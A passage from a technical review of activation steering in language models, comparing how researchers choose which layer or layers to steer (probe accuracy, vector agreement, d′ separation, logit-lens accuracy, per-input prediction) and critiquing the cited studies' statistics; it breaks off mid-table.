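When Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector at later layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The vector's relative strength also fell with depth, but that gradual decline wouldn't easily explain a sudden drop. The researchers suggest that by then the model has already used the information, so changing it no longer influences the model.

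If so, the number of remaining layers isn't quite the right measure, because the effect collapsed with at least 14 layers still to come. The effect seems to depend on whether the layers that use the direction are still ahead. In a multiple-choice test, those may be the layers that turn an attitude into an answer letter.

### Where a concept is easiest to read and where it steers best

The two explanations so far suggest that steering works best after the model has computed the concept but before it has finished using it. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing how well a linear probe can identify an emotion at each layer with how well steering works there. Researchers often choose the steering layer by probe accuracy, which makes sense only if probing and steering peak at about the same layer.

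The probes and vectors used 375 texts, recordings and images expressing anger, calm, fear, joy or sadness. For the reading curve in Qwen2.5-Omni, the researchers trained probes on activations from audio or images and tested them on text. This test is stricter than usual because the probe has to find something common to different kinds of input. A probe both trained and tested on text could peak at a different layer.

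For the steering curve, they subtracted the mean activation on neutral samples from the mean on emotional ones and removed the two directions along which activations varied most overall. They then added the result at a single layer with c = 0.12, scaled to each activation's norm. In Qwen, they did this at each of the 28 layers in turn, for three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts, which produced 16,800 texts.

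Steering had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. The best layer was 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness. The classifier's probability for the target emotion rose by 0.19 for joy, 0.08 for anger and 0.04 for sadness, so most of the evidence concerns joy.

| Model | Best layer for reading | Relative depth | Best layer for steering | Relative depth | Correlation between the curves |
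|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 | 0.81 | 15 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The best layer for reading ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of the network's depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best range for steering is stable across architectures and that choosing a steering layer by probe accuracy is a mistake.

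The Qwen results support the second conclusion well. At layer 27, where the emotion was easiest to read, adding the joy vector raised the joy score by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector of equal length. This is causal evidence that a concept can be easy to read at a layer where steering doesn't work. Layer 27 is the last layer, so the result also fits the view that too little computation remains after a late layer for an added vector to take effect.

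But the two curves are related. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that either peaks at least five layers apart or a correlation below 0.30 would count as a dissociation. All three models met the first criterion, but their correlations were all 0.30 or higher. Layers where the probe did better also tended to steer somewhat better, so probe accuracy is somewhat useful for choosing a layer, even though its peak is a poor guide.

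Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle zone is about 26 times as strong as steering at the best layer for reading, but this compares four layers steered together (+0.55) with one layer steered alone (+0.02). Steering only layer 18, in the middle zone, gave +0.15, or about seven times as much as the best layer for reading, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.31. Both ratios are unstable because they divide by a number as small as 0.02.

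Three peaks placed at random along the network would fall within a span of 0.26 of its depth about one time in six, so these three peaks are weak evidence for a stable zone. One of them comes from MiniCPM, where steering hardly worked. Adding the joy vector at four layers at once, including layer 18, raised MiniCPM's joy score by only 0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12, so its peak at layer 19 could be noise. The other sweeps make a middle zone more believable than these three models do alone.

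#### A model with two thresholds

Wang and colleagues turned the trade-off into a formula. Let p(L) be the probe's accuracy at layer L, and let L_max be the number of the last layer. Then

effect at L ∝ max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ)

The first factor is zero until the probe's accuracy exceeds a threshold θ, which represents enough information being encoded. The second is zero unless more than τ layers remain. When both conditions are met, the predicted effect grows with accuracy and with the number of layers left, so it peaks at a compromise between the two.

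The researchers searched for the best θ and τ separately in each model:

| Model | θ | τ | Predicted peak | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The first two rows are weak support, because the researchers adjusted two numbers per model to match a single peak. The fitted values also have no consistent meaning across models. In Phi-4, more than 14 layers must remain for steering to have an effect, so the formula predicts no effect from layer 17 onwards, while in Qwen one remaining layer is enough. A real test would set θ and τ using some models and then use those values to predict the peak in others.

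The nine-layer error in MiniCPM is more informative, because no choice of thresholds could have avoided it. The probe's accuracy peaks at layer 10. At any later layer, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so neither factor can be larger than it is at layer 10, and the formula can never place the steering peak after the peak in probe accuracy. If the measured steering peak at layer 19 is real, something besides readable information and remaining layers must determine where steering works. Wang and colleagues suggest that each model has its own zone that the representation has to enter before it can be changed, but they don't yet have an independent way to measure it.

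They also used the logit lens to find the layer at which Qwen's choice of word is settled. This method applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer, to show which words would score highest if the computation stopped there. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth. At layer 23 it jumped to the top. Steering worked best at about layer 19, before this jump, which would explain why it failed at layers 25 to 27. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers only observed that the steering peak came before the jump. They didn't move the jump to another layer to see whether the steering peak moved with it.

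### Later layers may dilute or correct an early change

A vector added at an early layer has the most layers left to act on it, which may also be a disadvantage. In GPT-2 small, the activation becomes 4.3 times as long between an early layer and the end, so an edit with c = 0.5 at the early layer would amount to only c = 0.12 at the end if the vector stayed the same. But later layers also respond to the edit and may strengthen or cancel it.

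*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* proposes dilution to explain why steering had less effect in larger models: more computation after the edit "drowns out" the vector. The paper fits the largest effect y to the number of parameters x, in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

This formula has three adjustable constants and describes three models, so the good fit isn't evidence for its shape. Its values also fit the explanation poorly. It gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. If the best layer is about 40% of the way through, these models have roughly 19, 24 and 48 layers after the edit. The value therefore drops by 0.12 with the first five extra layers and by only 0.01 with the next 24. Other differences between the models, such as the size of the vector relative to the activations, could explain the decline just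 as well.

Better evidence shows that later layers change an edit, though not that they remove it. Heyman and Vandeputte compared how a steering vector and a prompt asking for sycophancy change a model's activations. Prompts change the activations of some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, whereas a constant vector changes every token equally. They measured the mismatch as the length of the difference between the two changes, divided by the length of the prompt's change, so the ratio is 1 without steering. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rose above 1 at the steered layer but fell below 1 in later layers, which had made the constant edit more like the prompt's change.

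In this case, further computation made the edit more natural, which would be a reason to steer earlier. The layer-13 vector also worked when added at earlier layers, which is evidence against strong dilution by the layers that follow. Later layers might still erase vectors added very near the input, but no experiment described here distinguishes this effect from the poor quality of vectors computed at those early layers.

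### One coefficient for every layer

Part of the advantage of middle layers could come from how researchers run the sweeps. Adding a unit vector with the same coefficient at every layer changes early activations proportionally more than late ones. If the coefficient is large enough to make the text incoherent at early layers but too small to matter at late ones, middle layers will score best even if every layer would work equally well at its own best strength.

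Setting the steering strength as a multiple of the difference of means can also distort the comparison between layers. Near the input, the average difference between the two sets of examples may be a tiny fraction of the activation's size, so adding it once hardly changes anything.

In Feng and colleagues' results, the "nervous" vector with a coefficient of 1 scored 19.5 at layer 15 and 45.5 at layer 20. Doubling the coefficient at layer 20 raised the score to 96.8, an increase about twice as large as the one from changing layers. The sweep used only one strength, so layer 15 might have matched layer 20 with a larger coefficient.

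Wang and colleagues largely rule out unequal norms as the only cause. Their vectors had the same length relative to the activation at every layer, but the effect in Qwen still peaked in the middle layers and vanished at both ends.

Comparing layers at the same relative strength still isn't necessarily fair, because layers may differ in how large an edit they tolerate. A fair comparison would find the best strength at each layer, subject to the same limit on text quality. The sweeps in the first table don't do this, so tuning might flatten the peak at the middle layers, although it seems unlikely to make the last layer effective for behaviours that need planning.

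### Exceptions

One sweep that tuned the strength at each layer found no advantage for the middle layers. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B-it, which has 48 layers, to improve its answers in nine languages. For each language, they found the three sparse-autoencoder features whose activity in that language differed most from the average of the other languages. They combined these features into one vector and added it only at the last prompt token. They tested the model on XCOPA, where it reads a sentence and chooses the more plausible cause or effect by answering A or B.

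On the validation questions used to choose the strengths, steering raised average accuracy most at layer 6, by 13.9 percentage points. Steering at layer 47, the last layer, raised it by 13.4 points. On separate test questions, steering at layer 47 raised accuracy from 54.5% to 65.8%.

This looks like a serious problem for the idea that a vector needs later layers to process it. But the gain at layer 47 may have little to do with language. Let u_A and u_B be the model's stored output vectors for the two letters and g the weights of its final normalisation. After steering at the last layer, the model answers A if

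(u_A − u_B) · (g ⊙ h) + α (u_A − u_B) · (g ⊙ v) > 0

The first term depends on the question. The second is the same for every question in a given language, because v is fixed. So the vector can only shift the model towards A on all questions or towards B on all questions. This improves accuracy if the unsteered model leans too far towards one letter. Its baseline accuracy of 54.5%, compared with 50% for guessing, is consistent with such a lean.

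In one of Wang and Koehn's control experiments, multiplying the final activation by a positive number left accuracy practically unchanged. This result fits the analysis above, since normalisation removes the factor and the answers shouldn't change. Counting how often the model answers A before and after steering would show whether a letter preference explains the gain.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to layer 6, where 41 layers still process the vector. This is a real exception to the middle-layer pattern, though it isn't clear whether the vector helped Gemma understand the language or indirectly changed its preference among the answer letters. Wang and Koehn measured only multiple-choice accuracy here, so neither result shows which layer is best for changing the language a model writes in.

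Other exceptions depend on the concept. In the omni-modal Qwen model, sadness had a second peak at layer 5 when steering was weak. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that steering towards particular entities had no effect at the middle layer of two small models but worked at a layer chosen with the logit lens. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that the best layer often differs between behaviours and between models. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the useful region varies so much between concepts that testing them all at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when a strong intervention exists at another layer.

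## Finding a good layer without trying every one

The best layer differs between models and behaviours, so the safest way to choose one is to steer at every layer and compare the results, but this can take a lot of computing time. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson and colleagues tested each combination of layer and coefficient by having the steered model answer 100 questions and a second model grade the answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, generating the answers for each combination took about five minutes on two GPUs. At that rate, trying nine coefficients at each of the model's 80 layers would take 60 hours for one behaviour.

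Researchers have looked for measurements of the unsteered model that predict where steering will work. These measurements can reduce the number of layers to test, but the coefficient still needs tuning.

### Agreement between examples

Robertson and colleagues start from the recipe that Chen and colleagues used for persona vectors. A language model writes five pairs of contrasting instructions, for and against the trait, and 100 questions. Each combination of an instruction pair and a question gives one positive and one negative run, so every layer has N = 500 difference vectors v₁, …, v_N. The researchers record them at the prompt boundary, before the model has written anything, and average the cosine over all pairs:

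A(ℓ) = 2/(N(N − 1)) · Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The agreement A is 1 if all the difference vectors at layer ℓ point the same way, and about 0 if they point in unrelated directions. There is no need to go through all 124,750 pairs. If m is the mean of the difference vectors after rescaling each to length one, then

‖m‖² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) · A

so with 500 vectors, A is almost exactly the squared length of m. That length is also the average cosine between one example's difference vector and the mean direction. At a layer with A = 0.25, it is about 0.5. Where A is low, a single steering vector is a poor summary of the examples behind it.

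In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) had already compared 36 sets of multiple-choice questions and found that sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Robertson and colleagues use agreement to compare layers within one behaviour.

They build the steering vector from activations averaged over the response, because such vectors steer better. But agreement between those activations was a poor guide to which layer to steer, so they choose the layer using activations at the prompt boundary.

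To test the method, they steered three models towards 20 concepts, such as sycophancy, hedging and constant references to cooking. They scored each setting by averaging two grades from 0 to 100, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for coherence. Over 50 trials, an optimiser used the results so far to choose each new combination of layer and coefficient. They compared a search over all layers with a search over only the 15 layers with the highest agreement.

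The restriction reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, which saves about half an hour per concept at five minutes per trial. But each search is measured against its own best score, so a restricted search that misses the best layer has an easier target. The restriction changed the final best score by only 0.16 points on average. The optimiser itself probably saves more time than the restriction, since on Gemma 3 27B it beat the best score from a grid of 39 settings after about 15 trials.

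In 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, the restriction noticeably lowered the final score, by up to 10.8 points. One of these was an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B. Agreement peaked in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25, near the end of the model. The restricted search excluded those layers and scored 46 to 48, compared with 53 to 59 without the restriction.

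Robertson and colleagues suggest a way to catch such cases in advance. They compute agreement a second time from the response activations and correlate the two curves across layers. If the correlation is below 0.2, they search the top 15 layers from each list, usually 20 to 25 in total. This rule applied to 21 of the 60 combinations and reduced failures from eight to four. The threshold seems to come from the same 60 combinations, so it still needs testing on new concepts.

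They don't test whether agreement is better than a fixed band of layers. Their lists of the best settings found allow a rough comparison:

| Model | Band of 15 layers | Best layers inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11–25 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28–42 | 19 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24–38 | 15 of 20 |

Together, these bands contain 88% of the best layers, while the 15 layers with the highest agreement include the best one 75% of the time. The comparison favors the bands because they were chosen with the best layers already known. The bands also lie at different relative depths, roughly 0.46 to 0.69 in Gemma 3 and 0.30 to 0.48 in Llama, so one model's band wouldn't suit the other. But someone who has already steered several concepts in a model can probably reuse the region that worked. Agreement would then be most useful for the first few concepts in a new model.

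### Separation along the steering vector

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia and colleagues rank layers by how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. Their formula simplifies to

d′ = ‖v‖ / s

where v is the difference-of-means vector and s is the typical standard deviation of the two groups, measured along v. If the means are 10 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 4, d′ is 2.5. The calculation uses only activations that researchers have already recorded to make the vector.

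Hundia and colleagues steered three models towards five behaviours. A full sweep of 22 layers with five coefficients took 110 runs per behaviour. Testing only the three layers with the largest d′ took 15 runs and, on multiple-choice questions, gave a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement. The largest shortfalls were for hallucination. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the three layers raised the share of matching answers from 0.32 to 0.76, but the best layer raised it to 0.96.

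In free text, the result depended on how they made the vector:

| Activations used for the vector | Top layer only | Best of top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Last response token | 33% | 90% |

The figures are median shares of the best layer's improvement. Testing three layers instead of using only the first one clearly helps, especially when the vector comes from a single token.

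*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) chose one layer by a similar measure of separation and steered with a fixed coefficient of 1. In three of five models, this did worse on average than choosing a layer at random. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probability of the matching answer was 61.1% with the chosen layer, 63.9% with a random layer and 64.3% without steering.

Their own measure favours layers where the difference vectors are spread far apart, which is nearly the opposite of agreement. It beat random choice in all five models, though by less than a percentage point in three of them. It's unclear why two nearly opposite measures would both work, but the multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. Each difference vector includes the difference between the letters A and B, which reverses direction depending on which letter is the matching answer. This lowers agreement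 and increases the spread for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Robertson and colleagues worked with free text, where this problem doesn't arise.

### Directions that rotate between questions

Even with a restricted search, some concepts took many more trials than others. Robertson and colleagues attribute this partly to directions that change from one question to the next. They take the pairs of difference vectors that share a question and differ only in the instructions, and call their average cosine γ. Their measure, "granularity", is

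G = γ / A

averaged over layers. Suppose that different instructions to be humorous give similar directions for a question about tax, with a cosine of 0.6, but that humour about tax and humour about gardening point in different directions, so that A is only 0.5. Then G = 1.2, and one averaged vector has to compromise between the questions.

Concepts with higher granularity had lower best scores (rank correlation −0.46 over the 60 combinations) and took more trials (correlation 0.37). These correlations are moderate, so granularity is more useful for flagging concepts that may be difficult than for predicting their scores. Changing how the instructions contribute to the average didn't help much. In tests on eight concepts, reweighting the instructions raised the score by 0.1 points, and dropping the least consistent one lowered it by 0.7.

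Granularity (G) is a flawed measure of rotation because disagreement between the instructions lowers it. Two vectors from the same question always come from different instructions, whereas a fifth of the pairs of vectors from different questions share them. Vectors from the same question can therefore agree less than vectors in general, which gives a G below 1. The values ranged from 0.73 to 1.30. Hallucination had the lowest value in both Gemma models, and in each model two of its five instruction pairs pointed away from the others. A low G therefore doesn't prove that one direction suits every question.

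### Predicting the next word from an intermediate layer

Billa uses the logit lens to predict where steering will work. The test prompts have one-token answers, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". For each prompt, the lens chooses the token with the highest score in

W · Norm(h)

where h is the activation at the chosen layer, Norm is the model's final normalisation, and W is its output matrix, which holds one stored vector per token. The lens accuracy at a layer is the share of prompts for which this token is the correct answer.

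The argument for using lens accuracy to choose a layer is that the output step is approximately linear. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the token scores by about W · Norm(v), where W is the output matrix, so steering works if this raises the target word's score. Lens accuracy shows whether the output matrix can already decode the model's answers from the activations at a given layer. The argument leaves out the remaining layers' effect on the vector, so it should hold best near the end of the model.

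#### Three regimes

Low lens accuracy could mean that the activation doesn't contain the answer yet, or that it does but the output matrix can't decode it. To tell these apart, Billa trains a small network to correct the activation before applying the lens, then measures the accuracy again.

| Lens accuracy | Accuracy with the trained correction | Billa's interpretation | Prediction for steering |
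|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The model doesn't yet represent the answer | No method works |
| Low | High | The answer is present, but not in a form the output matrix can read | Difference-of-means vectors fail; non-linear methods might work |
| High | High | The output matrix can read the answer | Difference-of-means vectors work |

In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five types of question Billa tested. It then rose quickly. For arithmetic, it went from 0.4% at layer 20 to 26% at layer 21 and 69% at layer 23. Billa places the middle of the model in the second regime for all five types. That fits the results for sequences, geography and arithmetic, where accuracy with the trained correction had passed 50% by layer 11. For analogies and for changes to words, such as plurals and opposites, accuracy with the correction passed 50% only at layers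 19 and 20, after lens accuracy had begun to rise, so the middle of the model looks closer to the first regime for these two types.

The boundary between the first two regimes is doubtful, because the correction network may compute some answers itself. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it recovered most of the correct answers from layer 1. This is more likely because the network learned which day follows Wednesday than because the model had finished the task after one or two layers. Billa also didn't test whether non-linear methods work in the second regime.

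#### How well it chose layers

Across layers, the correlation between lens accuracy and the steering effect ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the type of question. Some of this correlation is due to depth, since both rise towards the end of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the correlation over all five question types was 0.78, and it fell to 0.51 after controlling for layer number.

Steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible effect for all five types. But always using the second-to-last layer did almost as well, achieving 79% for geography, 92% for arithmetic and nearly 100% for the other three. The method also has to exclude the last layer, where the lens is unreliable. Otherwise it would have chosen that layer for geography and achieved 0.1% of the best effect.

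The method may be more useful for deciding whether to steer at all. Billa tested 24 concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia. A concept's highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many concepts had values near zero on both measures, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

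Steering this way can fail even when the concept is readable. For "even" and "odd", lens accuracy reached 27%, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering vector, "odd" ranked below 13,000th among the tokens.

#### From London to Paris

In a test with generated text, Billa made a vector from 20 prompts whose answer was Paris and 20 whose answer was London. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering at layer 13 of 16 made it name Paris as the capital of England. In both models, steering at the middle layer left the example completions unchanged.

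This shows that the middle layer is sometimes a bad default, but it may not show that steering there can't work. Billa used a coefficient of 1 at both layers, and the difference between London and Paris prompts may be much smaller in the middle of the model, so a larger coefficient there might have had an effect.

#### Why the results may not apply to traits

A one-word answer is an unusually favourable case for steering at a late layer, because the steering only has to raise the probability of "Paris". Steering for sycophancy or corrigibility has to change what the model says over many sentences, and late-layer steering had almost no effect on free text in the emotion sweep of Qwen2.5-Omni.

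Logit-lens accuracy isn't defined for a trait like sycophancy, because no single next token is the correct one. Hundia and colleagues give this as their reason for preferring d′. Billa suggests using the first token of an answer, or the total probability of all suitable tokens, but hasn't tested either systematically. For refusal, Billa instead measured how well activations separate harmful from harmless requests, which is closer to d′ than to logit-lens accuracy.

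Hundia and colleagues tried to tell from the output's activation whether steering had worked on an individual question. They checked which side of the midpoint between the two group means the activation fell on. For three of their five behaviours, this check agreed almost perfectly with the model's one-token multiple-choice answer, but it was unreliable in free text.

### Why probe accuracy is a poor guide

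A familiar method is to steer at the layer where a linear probe is most accurate, but in the models Wang and colleagues tested, that layer was often far from the best one for steering.

Probes can do well at every layer, which makes them less useful for choosing one. Billa's probes were more than 93% accurate at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, so the differences in accuracy were little help in predicting where steering would work. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best steering layer. With 2,304 numbers per activation, a classifier can find a direction that separates almost any two groups, whether or not the model uses that direction.

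The probe's accuracy may also be misleading. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to separate those 10 from the rest, always guessing "not November" would have been 98% accurate.

Measuring d′ avoids some of these problems. It keeps rising after accuracy has reached 100%, and it describes the direction that the researcher will add, whereas a probe can succeed using a completely different one.

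*Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model at layer 9 because probes for all the paper's topics were close to their best there. Steering with the probe's weights at that one layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the change in the model's activations disappeared after a few layers.

In speech recognition models, probe accuracy is sometimes a useful guide to which layer to steer, but not always. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, trained probes to identify a speaker's sex, age or accent at every layer of three models. They then steered recordings from groups with more transcription errors towards groups with fewer, to see whether the errors decreased. For sex in the Whisper model, the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. The probe was most accurate at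 layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23. For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for the probe and 12 for steering.

This is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem. The probes measured an attribute of the speaker, while the researchers measured success by counting wrong words, and the two may not be related. The benefits were also small. In the settings that Bourrel and colleagues selected for a second test, steering lowered the word error rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. With effects this small, chance can easily determine which layer does best.

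The same experiments produced a more convincing result in the Wav2Vec2 model. Steering male speakers' recordings towards the female group raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to nearly 100%. By the last layer, the share was about 40% with or without steering, and steering had slightly increased word errors. So even when a probe just after the steered layer detects the intended change, the output may not change.

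### A different layer for each input

All the methods so far choose one layer per behaviour. If a concept's direction can change between questions, the best layer might change too. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with difference-of-means vectors and 13 sets of 1,000 two-option questions on traits such as narcissism and beliefs such as utilitarianism.

For each question and layer, they varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured

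log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer)

They then fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector shifts the answer in the intended direction, and a steeper slope means a larger change per unit of coefficient.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer, and using each question's own best layer would increase the slope by 55%. In Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, the average distance was 6.5 layers and the increase would be 86%.

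Nobody can achieve these gains in practice, because they require testing every layer on the question first. They also include some luck, since choosing the highest of 32 or 40 slopes would give a gain even if the slopes varied at random.

Gadgil and colleagues also give a toy example of how the best layer can depend on the input. The toy model has four tokens and a score for the target behaviour. For one token, steering at layer 1 raises the score from 1 to 3, while steering at layer 2 lowers it to 0. For another, steering at layer 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0, while steering at layer 2 raises it to 6. The example depends on the behaviour score being a non-linear function of the model's word scores, because with a linear function the same layer would be best for every token.

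#### What a trained predictor achieved

The researchers convert the prompt into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, and a small neural network uses the vector to choose the layer. They trained the network on 400 questions per behaviour, after trying every layer on each question to find the best one, and tested it on 500 others.

| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope, fixed layer | 1.259 | 1.493 |
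| Average slope, predicted layer | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| Gain from the predictor | 19% | 12% |
| Gain from knowing the best layer | 55% | 86% |
| Questions pushed the right way, fixed layer | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| Questions pushed the right way, predicted layer | 84.6% | 85.4% |

The predictor therefore achieved roughly a third of the possible gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. The last two rows are more important, because a longer vector at the fixed layer would also make the average slope steeper, just as a larger coefficient would. A larger coefficient can't make a negative slope positive, so the rise from 75% to 85% in Llama is good evidence that changing the layer helps. The rise in Qwen was small, at two points.

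In Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, the predictor raised the share of questions pushed the right way from 52% with the fixed layer to 78%. The fixed layer was hardly better than chance, so part of the gain reflects how badly a single layer can do. The predictor kept its advantage when the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour to prompts, though it hadn't seen such instructions in training.

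Gadgil and colleagues tested longer answers using questions about truthfulness and safety. The predictor found the best layer only about 45% of the time for truthfulness and 40% for safety. Choosing a slightly worse layer can still help, since even the third-best layer for each multiple-choice question beat the fixed layer on average. On the safety questions, the average slope for Llama rose from −0.05 to 0.86. These slopes are based on the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so they don't measure how much the generated text changed. GPT-5.5's grades of generated answers showed no substantial loss of fluency or coherence at a coefficient of 1.

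### Cost, data and kind of behaviour

| Method | Data needed | Cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Robertson and colleagues) | The contrasting examples used to make the vector | About 8 trials on average to reach 95% of the best score | 20 traits and topics in free text |
| Separation, d′ (Hundia and colleagues) | The same examples | 15 steered runs for three layers and five coefficients | Five behaviours, multiple choice and free text |
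| Lens accuracy (Billa) | Prompts with a one-token correct answer | One unsteered pass per prompt, plus about 10% | Mostly one-token answers |
| A layer for each input (Gadgil and colleagues) | Hundreds of examples with a known best layer, and an embedding model | About 77,000 steered passes per behaviour in a 32-layer model, plus up to a second per prompt in use | 13 behaviours in multiple choice; prewritten answers on truthfulness and safety |

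The figure of 77,000 comes from 400 training questions, 32 layers and six non-zero coefficients. Gadgil and colleagues argue that their method needs no more data collection than choosing a fixed layer, which also takes a full sweep. That is true only if the sweep for the fixed layer uses the same 400 questions. Hundia and colleagues chose between layers using 50 questions for multiple choice and 32 for free text. Predicting a layer for each input can therefore improve steering after a thorough search, but it doesn't make the search smaller.

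For a trait in free text, agreement and d′ are the natural measures to try first, because both take little computation once the vector exists and researchers have tested both on generated answers. Lens accuracy suits facts and other one-word answers, though trying the last few layers may work about as well there. None of these studies compares the four methods on the same models and behaviours, so it isn't yet clear whether agreement or d′ gives the better shortlist of layers.

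## Steering at one layer or at several

Researchers can also add vectors at several layers at once. In *LayerNavigator*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that steering a single layer improves behaviour only to a limited extent and that steering several could give stronger control. Choosing which layers to combine is difficult, since a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three. Each extra layer also makes the total edit larger unless researchers reduce the coefficient.

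### How edits add up

A layer adds its output to the residual stream without erasing what is already there, so a vector added at one layer carries on to the next. Let Δ be the difference between the steered and unsteered activation on entering a layer, and let f be the layer's computation. If we add αv as the stream leaves the layer, the new difference is

Δ_new = Δ + [f(h + Δ) − f(h)] + αv

The first term carries the earlier edits forward. The bracketed term is the layer's response to those edits, which can strengthen or partly cancel them. The last term is the new edit. Without these responses, the edits would simply add up.

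Suppose that activations have norm 100 at every layer, and we add the same vector, of length 10 and orthogonal to the activation, at eight layers:

| Edit | Direct contribution at the last steered layer | Relative strength | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coefficient at each of eight layers | 80 | 0.8 | 39° |
| One-eighth of the coefficient at each | 10 | 0.1 | 6° |
| Full coefficient at one layer | 10 | 0.1 | 6° |

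If adding a vector at strength 10 to each of eight layers works better than adding it at strength 10 to only one, the reason could be the number of layers or the eightfold difference in total strength. It is fairer to compare the single edit with one that divides the same total across the eight layers, adding 1.25 at each, though this comparison still isn't perfect. When the single edit is made at the first of the eight layers, the other seven all receive a shift of 10, whereas the divided edit builds up from 1.25 to 10.

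Each layer usually has its own vector. If K vectors have equal lengths and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, their sum is √(K + K(K − 1)ρ) times as long as one of them. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.65 between the vectors from layers 13 to 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and up to 0.92 for neighbouring layers. At an average cosine of 0.65, the sum of three vectors is 2.6 times as long as one of them, and the sum of five is 4.2 times as long.

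Difference-of-means vectors from different layers overlap. The vector for layer 15 is the vector for layer 14 plus the average difference in what layer 15 itself adds, so steering with both applies the layer-14 vector twice.

A fair comparison between steering at one layer and at several should at least match the total strength, but few studies do this. Nguyen and colleagues steered one, two or three layers with a coefficient of 1 at each. Nelwan and Wicaksono compared a coefficient of 1 with 1/√K, where K is the number of layers, which keeps the total constant only if the vectors are orthogonal. If the cosine between vectors is 0.65, the total with this scaling is 1.5 times that of a single vector for three layers and 1.9 times for five. Neither study tuned the coefficient for each number of layers.

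### When a single edit fades

One reason to steer at several layers is that an edit at one layer can disappear before it reaches the output. This happened to the probe-weight edit in *Stories in Space*, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rated how happy or sad each one was after every sentence. When the researchers steered layers 7 to 14 together, the shift lasted to the output.

The paper concludes that later layers corrected the single edit. But each layer has its own probe, so if the probes' directions change with depth, the vector could still be in the stream without affecting later probes' readings. The paper also doesn't mention dividing the strength among the eight layers. If each layer received the full amount, the total was up to eight times as large, and a single edit of that size might have lasted too.

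Difference-of-means vectors worked at a single layer in the same model. They affected unintended emotions less than the probe vectors did, although their largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller. The fading may therefore come from using probe weights as steering vectors, rather than from single-layer steering in general.

### The same layers with a smaller coefficient

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which both have 32 layers, on yes/no questions about six traits and beliefs. They measured the probability of the answer that matches the trait. To check fluency, they had each model explain its answer and used GPT-2-medium to measure how much the explanation's perplexity rose.

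One experiment ranked the layers by their average effect on the test questions, then steered at the one to five highest-ranked layers. The table shows Llama's results for the desire to create allies.

| Layers steered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
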